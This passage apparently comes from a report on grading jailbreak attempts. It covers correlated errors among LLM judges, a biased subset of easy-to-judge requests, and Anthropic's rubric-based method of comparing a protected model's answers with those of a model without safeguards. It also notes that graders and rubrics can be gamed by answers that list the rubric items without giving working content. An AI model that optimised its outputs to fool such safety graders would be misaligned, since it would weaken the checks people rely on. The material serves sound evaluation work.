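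A panel of judges would help if its members made different mistakes. The audit team scored the judges' agreement from 0 (an even split) to 1 (the same verdict from all). On several requests, the judges were almost unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels. On answers that all the other judges had misclassified, one judge's accuracy fell from 54 to 17 percent and another's from 59 to 30 percent. If the judges' errors had been independent, accuracy would have stayed about the same.

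The team's other proposal is to test on requests that are easier to judge. They selected the 41 of 100 requests on which the judges were most accurate, which raised average accuracy to 70 percent. That figure may be optimistic, since the team used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure accuracy. A tester who uses only these requests would learn nothing about harms that judges find hard to recognise.

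### Grading against a model without safeguards

A stricter judge can check what an answer contains instead of whether it sounds compliant. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used this approach at Anthropic to grade human attempts to get around safeguards against questions about weapons of mass destruction. The grading has four steps:

1. A model without safeguards answers the target question.
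2. A language model turns the key information in such answers into a rubric, or list of criteria.
3. Several calls to a language model check the answer from the protected system against the rubric.
4. The answer counts as harmful if it meets at least half as many criteria as the answer from the model without safeguards.

If the model without safeguards meets 16 of 20 criteria, a successful jailbreak has to meet at least eight. An answer that agrees to the request and then changes the subject would meet almost none of them. This threshold measures usable harm more closely than the audit's compliance scale does.

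However, the threshold depends on the comparison model. If that model meets only four criteria, an answer needs to meet only two to count as harmful, even though it may contain little useful information. Language models also write and apply the rubric, so a factual error in the original answers could become a criterion, and a fluent but wrong answer might still pass.

Anthropic also counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability only if it succeeded on at least six of eight questions. If the grader wrongly passed 5 percent of inadequate answers and its errors were independent, an attack that failed on all eight questions would reach that threshold only about four times in ten million. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because one attack may give all its answers a similar style.

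*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* proposes replacing the single verdict with several simpler tasks, which is meant to avoid false positives even if it misses some real jailbreaks. The paper warns that this judge may also be vulnerable to attacks that optimise its score. Rubrics carry the same risk. In later rounds, Anthropic gave participants some of the rubrics, which improved their submissions. An automated search with the same access might learn to find responses that mention the listed items but don't give working instructions.
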